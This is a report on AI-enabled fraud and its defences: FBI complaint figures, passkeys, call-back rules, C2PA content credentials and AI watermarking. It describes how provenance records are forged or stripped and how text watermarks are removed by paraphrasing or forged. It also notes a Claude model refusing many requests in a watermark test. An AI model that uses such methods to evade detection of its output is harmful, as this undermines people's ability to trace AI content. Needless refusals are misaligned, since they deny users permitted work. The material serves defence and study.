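Some impostors use video interviews to get jobs. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) describes interviews in which a candidate's lips do not match the voice, or a cough is heard but not seen. According to the report, the usual aim is to gain access to the company's private network. The FBI also issued two warnings in 2025 about North Korean IT workers, one of which covered data extortion.

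A better login system does not help, because the failure comes before the first login, as with the fraudster who registers as a supplier on another company's papers. The employer has to verify the person's identity properly before it issues a laptop or an account, for example by checking identity documents in person and confirming that the person who collects the laptop is the one who sat the interview.

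### What the loss figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.9 billion. It labelled 22,364 of the complaints (about 2%) "AI related", with losses of $893 million (about 4% of the total).

The FBI applies the label when the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", which does not establish whether the fraudsters used AI. A victim who never suspects that a voice was cloned will not mention AI, so the complaint is not counted. The FBI notes that many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI may be involved. But a complaint about a fake fund that claimed to trade with AI would fit the wording even if the fraudsters had used none.

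| Type of crime | All losses | Losses in AI-related complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8.65 billion | $632 million |
| Business email compromise | $3.05 billion | $30 million |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million |
| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million |

Business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a payment, is the category closest to the Arup case. Only 135 of the 24,768 complaints of that type mentioned AI. The AI-related share of losses was about 1%, which is best read as the share that victims noticed and reported. The employment figure does not measure fake applicants, because the FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against people who believe they have been hired. The romance and confidence category includes "distress" calls, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Victims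 reported losing more than $5 million to these calls.

The report's breakdown of AI-related complaints by type adds up to 13,496 complaints and $799 million, well short of the headline totals. The label is new, so there are no earlier figures to show a trend.

### How a passkey defeats a perfect imitation

If people cannot reliably recognise a fake email or voice, one answer is a login that does not depend on their recognising anything. A passkey does this with the digital signatures described earlier:

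1. When the director sets up a passkey with his bank, his phone generates a pair of keys for the bank's web address. The bank stores the public key. The private key stays on the phone or in an encrypted store that his devices share.
2. When he logs in, the bank sends a challenge, a long random number that it uses only once.
3. His browser looks at the address of the page that is actually open and offers only passkeys registered for that address.
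4. He unlocks the phone with a fingerprint or PIN, and the phone signs the challenge together with the address.
5. The bank uses the public key to check the signature, and confirms that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

Suppose an AI-written email leads a bank customer to a flawless copy of the bank's page, at an address that differs by one letter. The customer may not notice, but the browser compares the addresses exactly and finds no passkey for this one. Relaying a real challenge from the bank would also fail, because any signature made on the fake page would contain the wrong address and the bank would reject it.

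A six-digit code from a text message or an app has no such link to the site. The director can type it anywhere, so a fake page can collect it and use it at the real bank within seconds. AI makes the imitation more convincing, which helps an attacker get the code but does nothing against the passkey.

This protection disappears if the bank keeps a weaker login as a fallback. An attacker can use the fake page to tell the customer that passkeys are temporarily unavailable and ask for the password instead. Most passkeys also use the 256-bit elliptic curves discussed in the first part of this report, which Valsorda suspects are weak. To exploit such a weakness, an attacker would still need the passkey's public key, which normally goes only to the site that uses it.

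### Recovery, stolen sessions and approved payments

People lose phones, so every service needs a way to restore access. An attacker might call the firm's help desk, claim to be the director and ask the agent to register a new phone. The agent then has to verify the caller's identity without the passkey. If the agent relies on the voice, the listening experiments suggest that a cloned one could fool them. Security questions are hardly better, because attackers can research their targets cheaply. The tool in the 2024 phishing experiment found accurate and useful information about 88% of its targets on the public web, at a cost of about four cents per email. Once the agent registers the new phone, the attacker has a valid passkey and can log in as the director.

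The simplest remedy is to have everyone register a second passkey on a separate device, which makes such calls rare. For the rest, the help desk can ring the employee on the number already on file, or ask a manager who knows him to confirm the request over a separate channel. It can also notify all his existing contact addresses and wait a day before the reset takes effect. Because the delay also locks out honest employees, a firm may want to reserve it for accounts that control money or other people's access.

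Passkeys do not prevent session theft. After a login, the site gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that keeps the user logged in from page to page. Malicious software on the director's computer can copy the token, and the attacker can then use it on another machine without the passkey. Sites can limit the damage by making tokens expire quickly and asking for the passkey again before a sensitive change. A stronger measure ties the token to a key held in the computer's hardware, so that a copy is useless on another machine. Czybik and colleagues also recommend planning for a break-in by giving each account only the access it needs and dividing the network so that one stolen account does not open the rest.

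Neither measure would have saved Arup. A bank can go further and require the customer's device to display and sign the payee and amount of each payment, which stops malicious software from altering them. But an employee who believes that the finance chief wants the money sent will read the details, find them correct and sign, so the defence has to come from the rules for approving payments.

### Call-backs and code words

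Under a call-back rule, a clerk who receives an unusual request ends the conversation and calls the supposed sender on a number from the firm's own records. An attacker can fake any face on the incoming call, but to answer the outgoing one he would have to control the supposed sender's real phone. The clerk uses the firm's records because a number given in the suspicious email or by the caller would connect her to the attacker.

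The rule can still fail. An attacker might already have changed the number on file, so the firm should also treat a change of contact details as a sensitive request. He might also have taken over the director's phone number by deceiving the mobile operator. This fraud, known as SIM swapping, accounted for 971 complaints to the FBI in 2025. Finally, a director who confirms only that they asked for a payment may be thinking of a different one, so the clerk should read out the amount and the account number.

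The harder problem is social. Fraudsters ask for secrecy and speed to discourage a call-back, and a junior employee may feel that checking insults the boss. A call-back rule works better if it applies to every payment above a set amount, whoever asks, and if senior managers follow it without complaint. The employee then doesn't have to judge whether a voice sounds odd or accuse anyone of being a fake.

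Families seldom have payment procedures, but they can agree on a code word for emergencies. Cloning a relative's voice doesn't give a scammer the word if it appears in no recording. The word does have the weaknesses of any shared password. A caller may try to extract it ("I'm so upset I can't remember, what was it?"), so the person receiving the call should ask for it and never say it first. Anyone who overhears the word can use it later, so the family should choose a new one after each use. A caller who can't give the word may still be a relative in trouble who is too frightened to remember it, so the person should hang up and ring the relative's usual number.

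## Signed records of where content came from

Content Credentials are signed records that cameras, editing programs and AI image generators attach to their files. They offer a way to learn where a photograph came from after it has passed through several hands, when there is usually nobody to ask. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes the standard. The group formed in 2021 to combine a project led by Adobe with another led by Microsoft and the BBC, according to the NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025).

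### What a record contains

Suppose a photojournalist takes a picture of a flooded railway station. Under version 2.3 of the specification, which C2PA (2026) published in January, her camera builds the record like this:

1. It writes several assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. One might give the camera model and the location, and another might hold a thumbnail.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image file and puts the result in a further assertion. C2PA calls this a hard binding, because it ties the record to that exact file.
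3. It draws up a claim, which lists the assertions together with a hash of each one.
4. It signs the claim with its private key and attaches the certificate that identifies the signer.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a unit called a manifest and embeds this in the image file.

The hash in step 2 cannot cover the manifest, because the manifest contains the hash. The camera therefore leaves that part of the file out of the calculation. The standard lets manufacturers leave out other parts too, such as the ordinary location data that many cameras store in the file.

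The signature covers hashes of the assertions rather than the assertions themselves, so later software can delete an assertion, such as the location, without invalidating the signature. The software must declare the deletion and may not remove the hard binding. The camera can also mix random data into each hash, which prevents anyone from recovering a deleted location by hashing likely places until one matches.

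AI image generators use the same structure. A source-type field shows whether a model generated the file, a device captured it or a person edited it, as C2PA explains in its guide to labelling AI content.

### Whose signatures count

Anyone can generate a key and sign a manifest, so C2PA publishes a trust list of certificate authorities. To determine whether to accept a signer, the validator (the software that checks the record) follows the chain of certificates from the camera's own up to an authority on the list.

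C2PA calls a manifest "valid" if its signature matches and the certificate was in date, and "trusted" if the certificate also traces back to an accepted authority. A manifest signed with a certificate the forger made should therefore be rated only "valid". According to the NSA, early tools treated such certificates as trusted, but C2PA has since corrected this.

The listed authorities issue certificates for hardware and software, so the signature on the flood picture identifies the camera, not the photographer. The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion* defines an identity assertion, which a person or newspaper can use to add a name. The named person or organisation signs chosen assertions in the record, and the identity assertion contains this second signature.

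C2PA says manufacturers must put a product through its conformance programme before an authority will issue a certificate, and may also have to supply hardware-backed attestation. On 1 January 2026, C2PA froze the interim trust list that had served early adopters, but validators can still use it for older files, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative, the Adobe-led project that promotes the standard.

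### One photograph at four stages

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the flood picture. The editing program validates the camera's manifest, records the result and keeps that manifest in the file. It then adds a new manifest that lists the changes and contains a hash of the edited file. The newspaper's website has to add another manifest when it resizes the picture, because resizing changes the file again. A reader then uploads the picture to a social platform, which compresses it and removes all the manifests.

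| Where the viewer finds the picture | What the viewer can verify | What the viewer has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Straight from the camera | The camera signed this file, and nobody has changed the hashed parts since | That the scene was real |
| After editing | The editing program signed this file, and the camera's manifest is intact | Also that the program checked the original and listed every change |
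| On the news site | The site's software signed this file, and both earlier manifests are intact | Also that the site's software did the same, and that the caption is true |
| On the social platform | Nothing from the file | Everything |

After the first edit, the viewer no longer has the file that the hash in the camera's manifest describes, and can test only the newest manifest's hash against the picture. The link back to the camera therefore depends on the editing program, which could list the crop and omit another change. The camera's signed thumbnail gives a rough check. If it shows a person on the platform who is missing from the published picture, someone has removed them.

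### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature shows who signed the record and that neither the record nor the hashed parts of the file have changed since. It does not show that the record's assertions are true, as *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out. The C2PA specification leaves that judgement to the viewer.

Someone can exploit this limit by photographing a screen. If a hoaxer displays an AI-generated image of a flood on a good monitor and photographs it, the camera correctly records that it took a picture at a certain time and place. Every check then passes without anyone stealing a key or altering a file. The trick resembles a presentation attack on a face check, and a similar defence might help. The standard has an optional assertion for a depth map, in which a monitor would look flat. But many cameras don't measure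 depth, and a viewer would have to know to check the depth map.

### The Nikon certificates

Nikon released Content Credentials for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. Within days a user, Adam Horshack, found that he could make the camera sign a picture it had not taken. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* explains that the weakness was in the multiple-exposure function, which could merge an image from another source into a new one. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that he used it to sign an AI-generated image. This was closer to an injection attack, because the fake never passed through the lens. The camera's key stayed secret and its cryptography worked correctly.

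Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice*. Revocation cancels a certificate before it expires. Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* makes clear that honest photographers who had used the service also lost their proof of provenance.

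Revocation also works only if validators look for it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reported in September that the available tools did not check by default. When Horshack forced the check, his images failed, as they should. Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's validator still displayed the signature on such an image as valid. Another validator displayed it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation. (They date the revocation to November 2025, but the result in PetaPixel suggests that it was already in force in September.)

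C2PA makes the online check for revoked certificates optional because the query could reveal to an observer which picture someone is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues would prefer validators to download a list of all revoked certificates, which reveals less. C2PA rules this out because such lists can be large and slow to download. That objection seems weak for a newsroom, which could download the lists once a day.

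### Stolen and misissued keys

A stolen key is worse than the Nikon fault because the thief can sign any file with any assertions on his own computer. The owner can have the certificate revoked after discovering the theft. However, a signature remains valid under C2PA's rules if a trusted time-stamp shows that it predates the revocation, so that genuine older pictures are not rejected. Forgeries time-stamped before the revocation would pass too, unless the certificate authority backdated the revocation to the time of the theft.

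If a certificate authority's identity proofing fails, it can issue a certificate to someone posing as a camera maker, and the validator will accept every signature the impostor makes with it.

A forger might not need to steal anything if the signature method is weak. Version 2.3 allows only elliptic-curve signatures and RSA, an older method, so it has no post-quantum option. The permitted methods include the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects are weak. An attacker who could exploit such a weakness would easily find a camera's public key because, unlike a passkey's, it is included with every photograph the camera signs.

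### Weaknesses in the standard

Golaszewski and colleagues, one of whom works for the NSA, describe their study as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Besides the problem with revocation, they found that an attacker can replace a picture's trusted time-stamp without detection. The time-stamp protects the signature, but nothing in the signed data refers back to the time-stamp. An old photograph could therefore appear to have been signed this morning, provided the camera's certificate had not expired. They suggest putting evidence of the time into an assertion, which the signature covers.

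The researchers also changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone. The phone had left the location data out of the hash, so a validator displayed the false location without any warning. The signature had not strictly failed, because C2PA holds signers responsible for a location only if they put it in a signed assertion. A viewer who sees the location next to a valid signature is unlikely to know about this rule.

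Under C2PA's rules, a signed record, called a manifest, is valid only until the signer's certificate expires unless it has a trusted time-stamp. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file had not changed. US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months, so a manifest without a time-stamp could become invalid while they must still keep the file.

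Sources disagree about how much the conformance programme checks. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* presents it as validating that products create, sign and read manifests correctly. Golaszewski and colleagues found that it relies largely on manufacturers' self-reports, and that nobody examines the source code or how the product behaves. They studied version 0.1 of the programme, according to their full analysis, and later versions may be stricter. But the two validators that disagreed about the Nikon image had both been certified, which supports the criticism.

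Google and C2PA adopted some of the researchers' suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and in version 2.3 of the C2PA specification. Version 2.4, released in April 2026, addressed none of the remaining ones. The researchers advise against relying on C2PA for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. This advice is sound for a court that has only the file, but too strict for a newspaper that keeps the original and can phone the photographer, because the record is then only one of several pieces of evidence.

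### What platforms keep and show

The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials, a signed record of its origin, to eight social platforms. All eight removed the record, according to the text of the Post's article in the AI Incident Database. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, and it put the notice in the video's description. One video isn't enough to reliably estimate how often platforms remove these records, but removal by all eight suggests that it was routine.

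The publication Indicator ran a larger test in 2025. It published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on five platforms that had promised to label such content, and they correctly labelled 169, or about 33%. In a second audit, Indicator found large differences between the same platforms in March 2026:

| Platform | AI content labelled |
|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% |
| Pinterest | 67% |
| YouTube | About 50% |
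| TikTok | About a third |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) |

The simple average of these rates is about 46%, which would be an improvement if the two sets of posts were comparable. Neither audit measured whether a photographer's record survives an upload. A platform can read a record, display a label and then delete the record, after which nobody outside the company can check it.

Even when markings are not deleted, some platforms do not read every kind, according to IPTC, which maintains standards for photo metadata. Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own AI generator, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, because Meta marks them in a metadata field outside C2PA that those platforms ignore. Pinterest detected OpenAI's C2PA records but missed Google's.

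TikTok says it has labelled more than 3 billion videos as AI-generated, according to the marketing site Make Influence. That total includes labels that users added and labels based on watermarks. It does not measure how many AI-generated videos went unlabelled.

### Recovering a lost record

A platform that strips a manifest destroys only the copy in that file. If the newspaper has stored another copy in a searchable database, a reader may be able to find it from the picture alone. C2PA calls records with this backup Durable Content Credentials.

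One method is to give the picture an invisible watermark that contains a reference to the record. Another is to store the picture's perceptual fingerprint. The reader's software extracts the watermark or computes the fingerprint, then uses it to retrieve the record from a database. The NSA mentions experiments that recovered records even from printed copies.

A recovered record proves less than an embedded one. Its hard binding will not match the compressed copy, and the mismatch doesn't show whether someone altered the picture or the search found the wrong record. C2PA therefore forbids using a watermark or fingerprint as a hard binding. The reader learns who signed the original and what it looked like, but has to compare the two pictures by eye.

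Because the fingerprint tolerates small changes, it may still lead to the genuine record if a forger changes only the name on the station sign. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* also warns of "collisions", in which an attacker crafts a different picture so that the search matches it to someone else's record.

### Does a missing record make a picture suspect?

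The NSA and its partner agencies warn that, once Content Credentials are common, the public may come to regard media without them as suspect. The case for such suspicion depends on four premises:

1. Most honest people attach records to their pictures.
2. The records survive until someone views the picture.
3. Few forgers can attach a trusted record to a fake.
4. It is fair to treat a missing record as a reason for distrust, whoever took the picture.

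The first two are false at present, because signing is optional and platforms often remove the records. The third is only partly true, since anyone with a suitable camera can photograph a screen.

Even if adoption grows, a missing record will be only weak evidence that a picture is fake for a long time. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pictures, 100 are fake, and 5 of the fakes carry a trusted record. If 20% of the genuine pictures reach viewers with their records, 7,920 genuine pictures and 95 fakes arrive without one. About 1.2% of the pictures without a record are then fake, compared with 1% of all pictures. That share rises to about 9% if 90% of the genuine pictures arrive with their records, and reaches roughly half only if 99% do.

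Treating unsigned content as suspect works much better for a single source. If a ministry signs every picture it publishes, an unsigned picture on its own website is worth checking. The same isn't true of a copy on a social platform, because the upload may have removed the signed record.

The fourth premise is the hardest to defend. Someone who films soldiers beating a prisoner may be in danger if the file identifies the time, place or camera. If the camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone who links one picture to the camera's owner can link the others too. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* treats the records as a new source of data that others can store and use.

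C2PA responds that signing is voluntary, that users can remove the location and that nobody has to give a name. These choices reduce the danger from the record itself, but they don't help a witness whose video people dismiss because it has no record. The soldiers' commander could exploit suspicion of unsigned videos by calling a genuine one fake. People with older phones have the same problem, even if signing would be safe for them.

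A news organisation or human rights group can check the witness's account privately and sign the video in its own name. Viewers then have to trust the organisation instead of the camera. This protects only witnesses who can reach such a group, so the agencies are right to say that a missing record "should not automatically make media less trustworthy".

### Official guidance and adoption

The NSA published its guidance in January 2025 with the Australian, Canadian and British cyber security agencies. The agencies encourage organisations to prepare while the standard is still developing. The first step is to keep metadata intact as files move through their own and their suppliers' systems, which the agencies concede may be difficult. Organisations should then decide whether to add records at capture, during editing or just before publication. The agencies also recommend keeping originals in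 secure, preferably read-only storage, and adding watermarks and fingerprints so that people can recover lost records.

The Canadian and British agencies returned to the subject in December 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* covers signatures, time-stamping services, web archives and digital ledgers. It compares a good provenance service to a notary, an outsider who confirms what someone presented and when. It warns that organisations that sign their own records are unlikely to gain much trust. It also advises organisations to consider how long a record has to last, whether ordinary people can check it, and whether naming a contributor could endanger that person's life.

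In January 2025 the NSA expected C2PA's specification to become an ISO standard soon, but in April 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues noted that it was still neither a government nor an international standard.

Camera and software makers have adopted signed records faster than companies that distribute pictures. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey from October, reports that Leica introduced the first consumer camera with Content Credentials in October 2023. Other camera makers have followed, Adobe includes the records in its Creative Cloud programs, and AI image generators attach them to their output. Browsers and platforms are adding ways to check the records, but uploading a picture still usually removes them.

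## Watermarks in AI-generated content

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it remains when a platform deletes a picture's signed record. It can also survive some editing, but it holds far less information than a signed record. A text watermark, for example, indicates only that a particular company's model probably chose many of the words.

### Green and red words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. Several tokens are often about equally good, and a text watermark influences which of them the model picks. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a method that later studies still use as a benchmark:

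1. The software computes a hash of the token just written and uses it to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, for example half and half.
3. The software slightly raises the scores of the green tokens.
4. The model picks the next token from the adjusted probabilities, and the software makes a new split for the token after that.

A detector with the same hash function and random number generator can rebuild every green list from the text alone and count the green tokens, without access to the model.

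Suppose the clerk from the earlier example receives a 200-word letter, and each word is one token. Someone who wrote it without knowing the lists would pick green words about half the time, so the detector expects about 100, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or √50. It finds 130:

z = (130 − 100) / √50 ≈ 4.2

An unmarked text would score this high by chance about once in 90,000 times. The lists need not be the same size, and *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general formula, z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T), where T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green tokens and γ is the green share of the vocabulary.

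Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted a text as marked if z was above 4, a threshold that wrongly flags about 3 in 100,000 human-written texts. At that threshold they detected 98.4% of 200-token texts from a small model. Repetition can distort z because a phrase that happens to be green counts every time it appears. The detector can avoid this by counting each phrase once.

If someone paraphrases the letter and replaces half the words, the 100 remaining words include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new words add about 50. With 115 green words, z drops to about 2.1. Unmarked text reaches that score about once in 60 times, so the result is no longer convincing. The loss can be even greater because each green list depends on the preceding word. If the replacements fall at random, only about 50 of the original words still follow the same word as before, and z drops to about 1.1.

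### Short and predictable text

The evidence for a watermark grows with the square root of the text's length. If 65% of the words are green, z is about 2.1 for 50 words, 4.2 for 200 and 8.5 for 800. A one-line message is therefore almost impossible to mark reliably.

Predictable text is hard to watermark at any length because the model has little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that names Isaac Newton's most famous work, where only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Principia". Code has the same problem because a different word would often break the program. When Claude corrects only the grammar of a human text, it may change too few words for the watermark to be detected.

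Most of the watermarked texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect were predictable, and the model had memorised some of them. When they left out the most predictable quarter of their sample, they detected the watermark in all the rest.

### How SynthID marks text

SynthID is Google DeepMind's family of watermarks. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described the text version, which Google uses in its Gemini chatbot. Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. It replaces the green list with a knockout tournament between candidate tokens:

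1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens (four in the published experiments) to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token a hidden score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities. Three rounds need eight candidates, and the same token can appear several times.
4. The candidates meet in pairs, and the one with the higher hidden score for that round goes through. The software breaks ties at random.
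5. The winner becomes the next token.

The detector uses the key to recompute the hidden scores and averages them over the text. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text.

Suppose a tournament has one round and the model gives "grey" and "overcast" equal probability. If "grey" has a hidden score of 1 and "overcast" has 0, "grey" wins unless both candidates are "overcast", so the model writes it 75% of the time. After a different phrase, the scores may be reversed. Averaged over all seeds, each word still appears half the time, but the average hidden score of the chosen words rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If only one word is possible, both candidates are the same and the average stays at 0.5.

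Because the average probabilities do not change, the mark should not make the writing worse. Google tested this by sending a random share of Gemini queries to a marked model and comparing nearly 20 million marked and unmarked responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In separate tests on smaller models, Dathathri and colleagues detected SynthID more reliably than the best comparable methods in texts of the same length. They also note that larger models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves fewer choices in which to embed a mark.

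### Images and audio

An image watermark can be added after the model has finished the picture, without influencing the model's choices. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes an encoder that adds such a mark and a matching decoder that reads it later. Because the encoder works on the finished picture, it can be used with any image generator. It can make tiny changes to many pixels, whereas a text watermark can only change the choice of words. The mark can also carry a payload, a short piece of data that Google adapts to different models and uses. *SynthID-Image* reports state-of-the-art results for one variant, but these come from the developer's own tests.

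Audio watermarks similarly make changes to the sound that are too small for listeners to notice. They have to survive compression, background noise and sometimes re-recording through a loudspeaker. Massin (2026), who heads Google's policy work with the EU institutions, lists the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs among SynthID's partners, along with Apple, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. In principle, a bank could check incoming calls for such marks, but a fraudster can choose cloning software that doesn't add them.

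Some companies use watermarks and signed records together. OpenAI puts a SynthID watermark and signed Content Credentials in images from ChatGPT, and has a web page where anyone can check an image for them.

### Removal

People can remove a watermark from AI-generated content or forge one on genuine content, and some models never add one.

In recent tests, the most effective way to remove a watermark from text was to have another model rewrite the text. *VOW* (2026) compared synonym replacement with paraphrasing by two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the much newer GPT-5.6 Luna. Paraphrasing weakened the watermarks far more and left none of those tested reliably detectable. The detector for the paper's own watermark identified fewer than 10% of the paraphrased texts.

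A larger comparison from 2025, WaterPark, tested 10 text watermarks against 12 kinds of attack. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) reports that, in that comparison, moderate paraphrasing reduced SynthID's detection rate from 99.8% to 49.8%, and one pass through ChatGPT brought every method's detection rate below 30%.

Tamim and Khan also ran their own test, in which they used a small open model to paraphrase texts marked with the green-list method, SynthID or Unigram, a green-list variant that keeps one list for the whole text.

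| Watermark | Marked texts detected before the attack | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the mark |
|---|---|---|
| Green list | 9 of 30 | 100 of 100 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 of 41 |
| SynthID | 6 of 30 | 58 of 59 |

The removal rates are less conclusive than they look because they come from repeated paraphrases of only 20 texts. The detectors missed at least 70% of the marked texts before anyone changed them, so the marks were probably weak to begin with. Tamim and Khan used an open-source version of SynthID, and Google's own system may do better. Their SynthID detector also wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), a rate that would be too high for a university that checks thousands of essays.

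*Vaporizer* (2026) may be consistent with these results, even though its best attack removed SynthID's mark from only 14% of samples. It counted a mark as removed only if the text's score fell below 0.5. If that score is the plain average described above, about half of all unmarked texts would also score above 0.5, so many of the other 86% of samples may have scored too close to 0.5 for a detector to flag them. The result suggests that traces often remain after a paraphrase, but a detector could still miss most of them.

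Paraphrasing watermarked text with a commercial model may also replace one watermark with another. Anthropic says that a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark because Claude chooses every word. The same should apply to a full rewrite. An attacker who wants unmarked text needs a paraphrasing model that adds no watermark.

### The impossibility result

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, asked whether a better design could solve the removal problem. They call a watermark strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove it without significantly reducing the quality of the content. They proved that no watermark can be strong if two assumptions hold:

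1. The attacker can judge quality, meaning they can tell whether a changed text answers the prompt as well as the original did.
2. The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a manageable number of these changes can lead from one good answer to practically any other.

An attacker can make a small change to the watermarked text, keep it if the quality has not dropped, and repeat. This requires neither the secret key nor any knowledge of the watermarking method. After enough changes, the text is effectively a random choice from all good answers and no longer depends on the key. A detector with a low false positive rate can flag only a small share of these answers. If the rate is 1%, it will flag the final text only about 1% of the time.

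The proof allows the new text to differ in meaning from the original. For example, a student hiding AI use only needs an essay that would get the same grade. The proof's assumptions fail if a prompt has a single correct answer, but then the model also has no choices in which to embed a watermark.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on text from Llama 2, a 2023 model. The average z-score dropped from 6.2 to 1.6 for the green-list method and from 8.2 to 1.5 for Unigram. GPT-4, which they used as a judge, preferred the originals only slightly. The attack also removed two image watermarks.

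In *Sandcastles in the Storm*, Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions and found them doubtful in practice. To test the first, they compared automated judges of quality with human ratings. The best judge had an F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of only 77%. To test the second, they took two different answers to the same prompt and made up to 1,000 changes to one of them. Language models still identified which answer had been changed in all 4,555 tests, so the text had not become a random choice from the good answers. The attack removed 26% of the watermarks, but only about 10% after people rejected the texts whose quality had dropped.

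The test of origins is weaker evidence than it looks, because an essay can lose the word choices that made up the mark and still be easy to trace by its argument and examples. The removal rates are more relevant, and they show that this attack often fails when the attacker has only modest models. Zhang and colleagues predicted that both assumptions would become easier to satisfy as models improved. The *VOW* results with GPT-5.6 Luna fit that prediction, but they come from direct paraphrasing and do not test the assumptions.

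Even if both assumptions hold, a watermark can still identify text that someone has copied and pasted with little change. Such a watermark can help developers keep generated text out of their training data or help trace an exact copy of an image. It also makes cheating and mass-producing misinformation less convenient. Zhang and colleagues call these watermarks weak, and accept that they are useful but "will not foil a determined attacker".

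### Forgery

An attacker can remove a watermark so that generated content passes as human, or forge one so that human content looks generated. To forge a text watermark, an attacker can collect many marked texts, work out which word choices the key makes more likely, and write new text with the same pattern. Tamim and Khan cite a 2025 study that demonstrated both forgery and removal against the green-list method, Unigram and SynthID. A forger could blame a company's model for text it did not generate, or discredit a genuine statement.

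A much simpler forgery exploits the watermark's ability to survive editing. Adding the word "not" to a long marked text may reverse its meaning but leaves nearly all of the mark intact. A digital signature would fail after the same change. A watermark that tolerates more editing is harder to remove but also allows more such tampering.

Even a correctly detected watermark is evidence only that an AI system processed the text. If a witness writes a statement in Arabic and asks Claude to translate it, the English version carries Claude's mark although every claim is the witness's. Anthropic says the mark does not show whether Claude wrote a text or heavily edited it. A model trained on another model's marked output can also inherit traces of the mark, as Tamim and Khan note, so a detector may attribute its text to the wrong model.

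### Models that never mark, and who can check

Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which people run on their own computers. SynthID adds its text watermark only when the software picks each token, so a user who controls that software can leave the watermark out. The phishing emails in the German university experiment came from open models. A missing watermark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote a text.

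Most readers cannot check text for a watermark. In December 2026 Anthropic's text detector was still in private preview, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some others can apply to use it, but a clerk who receives a suspicious letter cannot just paste it in. Companies also use different keys, so a negative result from one company's detector does not rule out another company's model. A public detector would be more convenient, but an attacker could use it to keep editing a text until the watermark disappeared.

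Outsiders have tried to detect watermarks without a key. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, asked Claude models to write a number and then choose one of four fruits. A watermark makes the choice depend on the preceding tokens, so changing the number should consistently shift the model's preference. A published version of this test detected no watermark in ten attempts on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

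Desyatirikov then used 40-digit numbers that differed only in the last digit. The digit shifted Fable's preference by 57 percentage points, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic listed as not watermarked at the time. The result was inconclusive under the rules set in advance, because Fable refused 44% of the requests and refused some digits more than others. An open model with no watermark also showed a shift of 59 points. Anthropic later watermarked the other two Claude models, and one of them then showed a shift as large as Fable's without refusing any requests. This makes a watermark the most likely explanation, but a regulator who wants to verify a company's claim would do better to demand access to its detector.

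### Legal duties to mark and label

Several governments now require marks or labels. These duties were in force in early December 2026:

| Law | In force since | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, newer systems | 2 August 2026 | Providers | Mark generated text, images, audio and video |
| EU AI Act, systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | Providers | The same |
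| EU AI Act, published content | 2 August 2026 | Professional users | Label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest |
| California's SB 942 | August 2026 | Large providers | Put hidden disclosures in images, audio and video, and offer a free detection tool |
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | Providers and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden labels in file metadata |

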